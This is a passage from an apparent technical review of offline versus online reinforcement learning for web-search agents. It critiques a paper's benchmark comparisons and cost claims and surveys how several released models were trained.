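| WebExplorer-8B, online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
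| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT and online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. DPO raised the SFT model's scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain, on GAIA, would amount to only four questions if the test had 103 questions, as the scores suggest.

The WebSailor rows are the strongest evidence against the paper's claim that online reinforcement learning is unnecessary. They compare the same agent before and after online training, which added between 6.7 and 15.8 points. Online training helped DeepDive-9B less, adding three points on one benchmark and less than one on another, and slightly lowering its score on a third. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks twice, once with offline DPO and once with a full online run.

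Zhou and colleagues list their search cost as zero, but this covers only training. Their agents searched the live web to create the tasks, the SFT sessions and the DPO pairs. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 sessions with 11 searches each would cost about $360, roughly as much as the 50 steps of GRPO. This estimate is rough because some steps are not searches and it leaves out discarded attempts. But offline data has to be paid for only once. The researchers released their tasks, sessions and pairs, so other groups can train on them without repeating the searches.

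### What released models use

Released models have been trained offline, online and with a combination of the two. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, offline DPO spread quickly because it was simple, with Hugging Face's Zephyr and Mistral AI's Mixtral among the early examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO at scale on both checkable and open-ended tasks. Zhou and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch as combining offline and online training, but "offline" there can mean SFT alone, so the list doesn't show that either model used DPO.

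These descriptions are vague about how often developers refresh the samples, the detail that matters most here. The original GRPO paper does not say clearly whether the policy gets more than one update between refreshes. One sentence mentions a single update after each round of exploration, which would make the method fully online, and most open-source versions work that way.

Kimi K2 and Tongyi DeepResearch can be downloaded, but without their training scripts. Zhou and colleagues could not estimate search costs for several agents, including these two, because details such as the number of training steps or the batch size were missing. A model's weights also do not record how many rounds of sampling produced them or who labelled the responses.
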